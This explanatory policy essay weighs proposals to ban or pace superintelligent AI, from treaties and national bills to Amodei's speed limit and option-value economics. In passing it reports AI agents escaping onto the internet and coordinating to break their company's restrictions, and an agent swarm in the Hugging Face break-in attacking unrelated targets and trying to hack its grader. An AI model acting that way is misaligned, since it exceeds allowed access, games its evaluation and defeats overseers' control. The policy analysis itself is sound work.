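In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The prohibition would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to show that superintelligence is safe before the state has shown that it is dangerous. The statement leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists and how the prohibition would be enforced.

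Scher and colleagues supplied much of that missing detail a month later. Their draft treaty would start with the United States and China, which would run an executive council and draw in other countries with sanctions or offers of security and access to AI infrastructure. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or the rules harder to verify.

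The cap of 10^24 operations is below what it took to train some models that were already public when the proposal appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They believed the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

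The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public, as Roll Call reported. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

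Sanders and Casar base their case partly on AI companies' conduct. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. The sponsors want to turn those promises into law. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

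In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* on 8 September. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, is harsher than the American one. An individual who intentionally or recklessly worked towards a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the model destroyed. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep registers of their customers. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban and rehearse every six months how the armed forces, police and intelligence services would respond if a superintelligence appeared.

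More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined. In a written answer to the House of Lords, a minister said it prefers to regulate most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). It has not ruled out narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

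### What the definitions would cover

Jerry Kaplan's objection was that no test separates a superintelligence from current systems. The two bills try to write one.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its cognitive abilities equal or surpass those of humans over a "broad range" of work, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Press reports said the bill covers AI that "exceeds" human ability, a much higher bar than matching it. AI that only matches people across most tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

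The first part might already cover some models released in 2026. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, it met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence when it was released.

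The answer depends on whether the comparison is with an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist in each field, and on how many domains make a "broad range". The summary doesn't specify either. Astra and its closest rivals would probably qualify if the standard is an average adult, since they do better than most people at mathematics, programming and many written examinations, but probably none would if it is the best specialist in every field. The words "easily be modified" could also make developers of open-weight models liable for what a stranger might add later.

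The second part is less likely to cover existing models, since nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests that any of them could overthrow a government. But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Frontier models have deceived people in tests, so a literal reading would cover most of them. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Whether that proved true of the pause would depend on how the new department interpreted the listed characteristics.

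Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI reaches human level (AGI), because AI that can do AI research as well as people might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. A legislator who accepts that argument should say that the law bans AGI, so that voters and companies know what they would be giving up.

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence by the threat it poses rather than by comparison with humans. It is a system that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A chess program stronger than any human clearly falls outside this definition. But nobody could safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so the draft relies on four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and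 developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction.

Under the draft, a court would presume that a company's work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if it had materially improved a precursor skill. The first of these skills is hacking, and frontier models already have at least some of it, since they have broken into outside computers on their own. Models that get better at programming also tend to get better at hacking, so a laboratory such as London-based Google DeepMind might risk prosecution for training its next general-purpose model, even if that model were far from superintelligent.

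The draft separately bans automated AI research, which is close to the target that Narayanan called more tractable than superintelligence. The ban applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage, which an inspector could check. "Nominal or perfunctory" human involvement counts as no involvement, but only in the draft's definition of precursor skills, so a company might satisfy the research rule by having someone approve each stage without reading it.

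All of these drafts, including the treaty, in practice set the limit at or near the current frontier. This partly answers Kaplan, because a regulator can set a limit well short of superintelligence without knowing where superintelligence begins. It also supports his claim that an effective ban would cover much more than its name suggests.

### Misfit and lost benefits

Anton Leicht's history of the EU AI Act shows the risk of fixing a compute threshold in law. The treaty would let governments revise its thresholds after it took effect, and would restrict the research that makes thresholds obsolete. These measures help with gradual change, but much less if someone finds an entirely new method, which Barnett accepts could make the whole approach obsolete. Supporters can reply that a cap that works for only five years is still useful, provided that researchers use the time to make AI safer.

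The research restrictions are also a drawback. Barnett thinks governments would need some of them to hold back AI development for more than a few months, and he suggests regularly interviewing researchers to check compliance. So a ban that fit the technology would have to govern what scientists may study as well as what companies may build.

Supporters answer the complaint about lost benefits by distinguishing existing AI from new AI. Under the treaty, doctors, programmers and companies could keep using current models, and developers could still train small ones. That would protect much of what people already gain from AI, but not the vaccines Kaplan hopes for if they needed a more capable general model. Scher and colleagues list lost capabilities among the treaty's drawbacks. They regard the loss as a delay, perhaps of decades, that is better than extinction but still serious for people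 who would die in the meantime. This defense is weaker for the Sanders–Casar bill, because its definition might remove models that people use today.

### Rivals and enforcement

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If one country stops and another does not, the first loses its lead and everyone still faces the danger. Scher and colleagues largely agree, estimating in 2025 that a unilateral American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause by the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it in other countries.

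This is why they propose a treaty with inspections. Each side would rely on its own intelligence services as well as shared inspectors, so neither would have to trust the other. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites. He also accepts that enforcement might in extreme cases require military force against a country that refused to stop. Enforcing the treaty could therefore start a war, and that risk should count against it.

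This objection applies more to the two national bills than to the treaty. The American pause would begin in the US while diplomats were still seeking agreements with other countries, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause on those terms. The British ban would apply only to work done in the UK. Its supporters see it mainly as a first step, and want Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build a coalition.

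### State power

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would concentrate power by restricting AI to a few hands. A ban differs from licensing here because it would forbid governments from building superintelligence too. The British draft explicitly binds the Crown.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that concern about government power is a reason to act early. Today a government could stop frontier development by controlling very large collections of chips, which ordinary people do not own. In ten years, if chips and algorithms keep improving, someone might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop, and a ban would then require far more surveillance.

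This is a persuasive case for an early ban over a late one, but someone who wants no ban at all need not accept either. An early ban might also become intrusive if algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, since inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters. The powers in the British draft are already broad. Ministers could order a company to stop an activity for six months, and renew the order, without showing that the company had broken any law, although they would have to give Parliament their reasons for each renewal. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, but judge the risk lower than on the present course.

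### Whether every year is the last chance

Sobel called the AI incidents of 2026 "an early warning shot" and added that "we may not get many more". Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, used the same image in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urged governments not to wait for another (Miotti, 2026). A sceptic could reply that campaigners can describe any year this way. If nobody can see a point of no return in advance, no evidence can show that it is still far off. If governments had accepted this reasoning in 2016, people might not have the models they now use, which have not led to a catastrophe so far.

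Barnett has a partial answer, because his argument concerns measurable trends. Analysts can count chips outside large data centres, estimate how fast training gets cheaper, and track how well developers can train models across scattered sites. If those trends stopped, the case for hurrying would weaken. But they mostly show that restraint is getting harder. Choosing between a ban now and the more modest steps Barnett recommends requires knowing how soon a model will become too dangerous to train, which these trends do not show.

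Technical progress could narrow the disagreement. If engineers found a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model had been deleted, training a dangerous model would no longer be nearly irreversible, and governments could wait longer to act. A test that reliably predicted a model's dangerous abilities before training would let them stop a particular project instead of a whole field. If neither is developed and training keeps getting cheaper, the argument for an early limit will grow stronger, even if the definitions in the present bills do not improve.

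## The case for preparing now and binding later

Barnett's recommendations, such as tracking chips and reporting incidents, also appeal to people who oppose a ban or think it is too early for one. Supporters of the middle position would adopt cheap measures like these now, because they keep options open, and leave stricter rules until the evidence justifies them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should find the case for keeping options open overwhelmingly strong. Accepting this argument does not require knowing when such AI will arrive.

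But a government can prepare and then never adopt binding rules. Preparing now and binding later works only if someone finds the evidence in time and a government acts on it.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may leave society unprepared or be too late to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition attributes the dilemma to AI capabilities improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

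This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but governments can do more about it. Collingridge worried about consequences that nobody could yet see. But much of the evidence about frontier models already exists in their developers' test results, incident logs and records of how employees use the models, and a legislature can order the companies to share it.

The 2025 report described two kinds of framework that might ease the dilemma. In the first, new evidence of danger triggers a safeguard. In the second, a developer must show evidence of safety before releasing a model. The choice matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because the developer could go ahead under the first framework but would have to wait under the second.

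### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the first approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not. People can agree to this even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects the promise to be almost no burden, while someone who expects it next year gets the safeguards in time. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the firms that would make such promises, and later joined the company.

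His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help.

Anthropic applied a trigger of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The trigger was a model's ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's staff and outside specialists tested for this ability with question sets and trials with people. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not say that the model had this ability, but could not rule it out. It treated this doubt as enough reason to act, and released the model with filters against weapons requests and stronger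 protection against theft of the weights already in place.

The interval between tests also matters, because a model that passed its last test could meet the condition before the next one. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for new tests every three months and whenever the effective computing behind a model (computing adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold.

This was a fairly easy case for a trigger because the engineers had prepared the safeguards in advance and Anthropic could still sell the model. But Anthropic had written the condition, run the tests and judged the results itself. That arrangement would be much harder to rely on if a trigger required a company to stop work on its best product.

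### Laws that produce evidence

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) addresses who holds the evidence about AI risk. Governor Newsom commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li led the work. The report argues that policymakers should count tests, simulations and comparisons with other technologies as evidence, not only harms that have already happened. For example, nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

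Their recommendations would give officials more information. Developers would publish their safety practices and test results, outside researchers would get legal protection for examining models, and whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation. The government would also collect reports of harmful incidents. If the same failure kept appearing in those reports, legislators could write a narrow rule against it instead of a broad rule against every failure they could imagine. California included several of these ideas in a law, SB 53, three months later.

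SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act still leave gaps. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A government relying on these laws for evidence could have missed a major incident.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can most easily document harms that are frequent, familiar and simple to measure, which a first loss of control would not be. AI companies also control much of the access that outsiders would need to study the danger. Tobacco and oil companies called for more evidence to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues think AI companies could do the same.

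They say that regulation should first aim to find evidence, and list 15 goals, including registering models, assessing them independently and reporting incidents. This is close to the California report. Their criticism weakens the case for waiting for proof much more than the case for preparing, but it also applies to the second half of the middle position, binding later. A company that supported disclosure in order to gather evidence could later say that the evidence was still too weak for anything stricter.

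### How Dario Amodei changed his mind

People who promise to support stricter rules once the evidence arrives have to keep that promise when they think the evidence has arrived. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concluded that it had.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little until then. In 2023 and 2024 it was hard to persuade policymakers that AI was more than another consumer technology, and no one knew what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might therefore have created paperwork while missing the worst risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. When the company fixed safety requirements in advance, he wrote, some that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, while major risks were left out. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own rules. Anthropic therefore supported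 transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. Amodei thought these were not enough, but they seemed to be all that was possible.

Amodei now considered that phase over. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security officials. He wanted an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He thought stricter measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

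Within three months, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

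Jerry Kaplan found the same episode reassuring. The disagreement illustrates why Karnofsky wanted conditions fixed in advance. After an incident, people on each side can interpret it to support what they already believed.

Amodei also argued that the value of a delay depends on when it comes. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of early limits can accept much of this and still point out that a pause takes years to negotiate, so diplomats would need to start before a delay became valuable.

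On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also describes:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
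3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second item goes further than his June proposal, which would have let the government block a model only at deployment, too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

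Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he asked for binding rules when he judged that the evidence had arrived, as supporters of the middle position must. In June he thought official action was at least a year behind the technology, and nobody has enacted his five elements. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

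### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait a set time before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could presumably sell the model to customers in the meantime, so the rule need not hold back useful products for long. The rule would have to cover rivals that bought access to the new model for their own research.

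Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) attributes the gap between what Amodei recommends and what his company does to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic has also delayed starting to train its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

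Forecasters have tried to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the group, proposes a different measure, a cap on the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable.

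| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
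| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement (Larsen and Dean) |

The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already cleared, which is only slightly behind the new one. All the estimates come from one group or its model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. He also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but a company might argue that no single update made its model "significantly" more capable.

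Even so, by these estimates a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, short of the extra year or two Amodei wanted. To gain that much time, his plan would need much longer waits or a strong version of his fifth element.

Larsen and Dean would first have companies regularly report how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and capabilities research, with an independent auditor checking the figures. A government could collect these reports for a year without limiting anyone, then impose a cap using figures it already trusted.

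### Turning "pacing" into a rule

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP examined their case in August and found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating their own research. In one open-ended safety project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers given similar time. IFP found less evidence that this automation was speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's benchmarks showed an acceleration, but those of Epoch AI, an independent research group, did not.

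IFP recommends turning pacing into an if-then rule. Officials would work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing into safety research, defences against misuse, or products that use existing AI. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could also help the two sides compromise, since part of their disagreement is about whether such rapid automation will ever happen.

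IFP did not think the evidence justified slowing anyone down yet. It proposed 23 preparatory measures and set five criteria for choosing them. A measure should target serious and irreversible harms, interfere little with the spread of existing AI, be worth having even if automated research never becomes dangerous, avoid punishing more cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

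One of the measures would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main office for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. The centre would write guidelines in advance for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Other measures would pay for technology that lets rival countries check each other's data centres, which might have to be developed years before anyone knew whether there would be a treaty that required it.

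IFP also defends preparation on political grounds. If a frightening incident catches officials without a plan, the public will still demand action, and politicians may choose something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly expects governments to try pacing soon, although nobody has agreed what it means, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version unless someone designs a better one now.

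### Whether a trigger would hold

A trigger can come too late even if everyone agrees that its condition has been met. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a nation of geniuses. If legislators start drafting a rule only when the evidence is convincing, the rule could arrive years after the warning. They could avoid this delay by passing the rule in advance and having it take effect only when the condition is met. But Leicht has doubted that politicians would bother with a law that has no immediate effect, so this solution requires the kind of foresight that the middle position was supposed to make less necessary.

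Companies can also weaken a trigger as it gets closer. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. IFP's thresholds are weak too, because passing one would only prompt officials to consider moving resources. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild response given that, as Constantin reports, the company announced it weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

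Amodei's experience with fixed lists of requirements suggests that some of this flexibility is useful. A legislature could keep it while making the strict outcome the default. For instance, a waiting period could start automatically with each more capable model, and an agency that wanted to shorten it would have to give its reasons in public. Companies would then have to argue for an exception instead of arguing that the evidence was unclear.

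Company self-interest makes it harder to trust any trigger that developers help write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on the whole industry could help a leading company keep its lead, or it could let rivals catch up while the company with the newest model waits.

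Stanton quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei argues that if one company defects, it can put the public at risk however careful the others are. That is a good reason to take the decision away from all the companies, including his own. His proposals for embedded evaluators and licensed testers would help, provided companies could not choose or dismiss their inspectors.

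### Too much power, or too little

Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear concentrated power more than superintelligence, could object to letting a government block the training of a model, because officials might use that power against a company they disliked. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. These measures would limit the damage if the industry captured a federal agency, but they would not help a company that the agency had treated unfairly.

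People who want binding limits think pacing is far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. If Anthropic built six more generations of models before losing control, a 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. Häggström also thinks Amodei should adopt the longer wait whatever his competitors do.

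Lifland is more sympathetic, calling the 60–90-day wait a good first step and seeing some value in practising with a shorter one. But he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume the work only if the talks failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

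Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage of several years. By that estimate, a modest speed limit would not let China overtake it. But if Lifland is right about the time needed, the United States would still need China's agreement to slow down for that long, and would have to begin negotiating well before any domestic trigger was reached.

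## How the costs of acting early and acting late compare

Supporters of all three positions can accept that a government may act too early or too late, but they disagree about which mistake would be worse. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first for dams and forests, then for carbon emissions and more recently for AI. Their models show what a person has to believe for waiting to be the better choice, but not whether superintelligence is dangerous.

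### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop but never restore. Suppose a dam would bring in 100, and the valley it would flood will turn out in ten years to be worth either 200 (a 40% chance) or nothing. Building now has an expected gain of 100 − 80 = 20, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But a government that waits can choose to build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, which gives it a 60% chance of gaining 100, an expected gain of 60. Even if the delay cost 15 in lost electricity, waiting would be better by 25.

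This advantage is a form of option value that the OECD calls "quasi-option value", the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year as Arrow and Fisher. The argument applies even to decision-makers who don't dislike risk, provided they learn something during the delay and are free to act on it.

People who want early limits can compare building superintelligence to building the dam. But a rule can also be hard to undo. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) examined both problems for climate change. A government might want to cut emissions further than its best guess justifies, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. It might also want to cut them less, because money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered if they turn out to be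 unnecessary.

These two effects work against each other, and either can be larger. Saphores and Carr, who studied investment in reducing a long-lasting pollutant, found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty was small, but when it was large enough, the best policy was to curb emissions immediately. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action becomes more valuable if learning is slow and a tipping point could come quickly.

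With AI, the lasting harm might be a dangerous model whose weights nobody can take back. The sunk costs of regulation would include money spent on compliance and useful products that companies never built. Critics of early rules tend to stress the sunk costs, while supporters of a ban tend to stress the lasting harm. An appeal to "keeping options open" therefore doesn't settle the disagreement unless someone compares the two.

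### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the comparison works. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose the danger is real with probability *q* and would cause a loss *L* if nobody acted. An early rule costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and averts a share *e* of the loss. A government that waits gets a warning in time with probability *w*, if the danger is real. It then passes a better-informed rule, which costs *C*′ and averts a share *e*′. Without a timely warning it suffers the whole loss. The expected costs are:

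- Acting now: *C* + *q*(1 − *e*)*L*
- Waiting: *q*[*w*(*C*′ + (1 − *e*′)*L*) + (1 − *w*)*L*]

Let *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *C* = *C*′ = 10, and suppose the early rule averts 30% of the loss and the later one 60%. Acting now then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 80. The expected cost of waiting is 52.8 if the chance of a timely warning, *w*, is 80%, and 82.3 if it is 30%. The two policies break even when *w* is about 0.34. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when a timely warning is less likely than not, because the later rule averts twice as much of the loss and has only a 10% chance of being needed.

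The government could also spend 5 on preparation, such as incident reporting and a testing office. If this raised the chance of a timely warning, *w*, from 0.3 to 0.6, the total cost of waiting would fall to 69.6, which is better than acting now or waiting unprepared. If it raised *w* only to 0.35, the total would be 84.35, worse than both. Preparation lowers the total cost of waiting only if it raises *w* by more than about 0.085. The middle position could fail this test, because incident reports do not raise *w* unless officials act on them.

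If *q* is below about 3.3%, the early rule costs more than the harm it could be expected to prevent, even if no warning ever came. Above that point, the break-even value of *w* rises with *q*, but more and more slowly. It is 0.17 when *q* is 5% and 0.47 when *q* is 50%.

When *L* is very large, the costs of the rules hardly matter, and acting now is better if *e* is greater than *w* × *e*′. In the example, acting now is better unless the chance of a timely warning is above one half. People who think human extinction is a serious possibility can therefore set aside most arguments about compliance costs. They still have to ask whether an early rule would do any good, since a rule that averts almost nothing fails this test however large the loss is.

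### If the government can revise an early rule

The example contains an assumption that favours waiting. A government that acts now keeps its crude early rule forever, even after a warning. Suppose instead that it can upgrade to the better rule when the warning comes, by paying another 10. The expected costs change as follows:

| Policy | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and never revise | 80 | 80 | 80 |
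| Act now and revise after a warning | 71.3 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| Wait | 82.3 | 70.5 | 52.8 |

The break-even chance of a timely warning rises from about 0.34 to 0.67. The early rule now works like insurance, because it matters mainly when no warning comes. If the loss is very large, acting early is better unless the warning is certain, as long as the early rule averts some of the loss and does not hinder the later rule.

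That last condition could easily fail. Companies that have adapted to a rule may lobby to keep it, and officials may defend a threshold because they chose it. Suppose that *w* is 0.5 and the early rule reduces the share of the loss that the later rule averts from 60% to 50%. Acting now and revising later would then cost 70.5, the same as waiting, so a fairly small amount of lock-in removes the advantage of acting early. An expiry date or a duty to review the rule would help, but only if the legislature used the review to improve it.

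### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The worked example leaves out how a government learns, which is central to the model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In the model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will not be one. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows.

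In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the loss from a short delay is small compared with the technology's long-run benefits.

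In the model, companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they do not bear all the damage. A tax on use or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct this. Both measures are closer to the EU AI Act's focus on particular uses than to a ban on development. A superintelligence that escaped human control would not stay in the sectors that had adopted it, so for that danger the model is little help in deciding where to begin.

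Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger just as time passes. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that they learn by using AI, which often reverses the advice. In his model, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to notice a harm before the second.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per unit of use and has a 25% chance of causing damage of 4. On average, the first period brings neither gain nor loss. If people can stop using AI later, they should adopt it fully at once, because they can learn whether it is harmful without an expected loss. If they cannot stop, they should adopt only about half as much.

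Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument is convincing for job losses, since no laboratory test could show how millions of employers will respond to a new tool. It is much weaker for loss of control, because that harm may be irreversible and researchers can learn something about it before release, as they did from the Hugging Face break-in. A government could let companies roll out hiring software to learn about its effects and, without contradiction, restrict the training of much more capable models.

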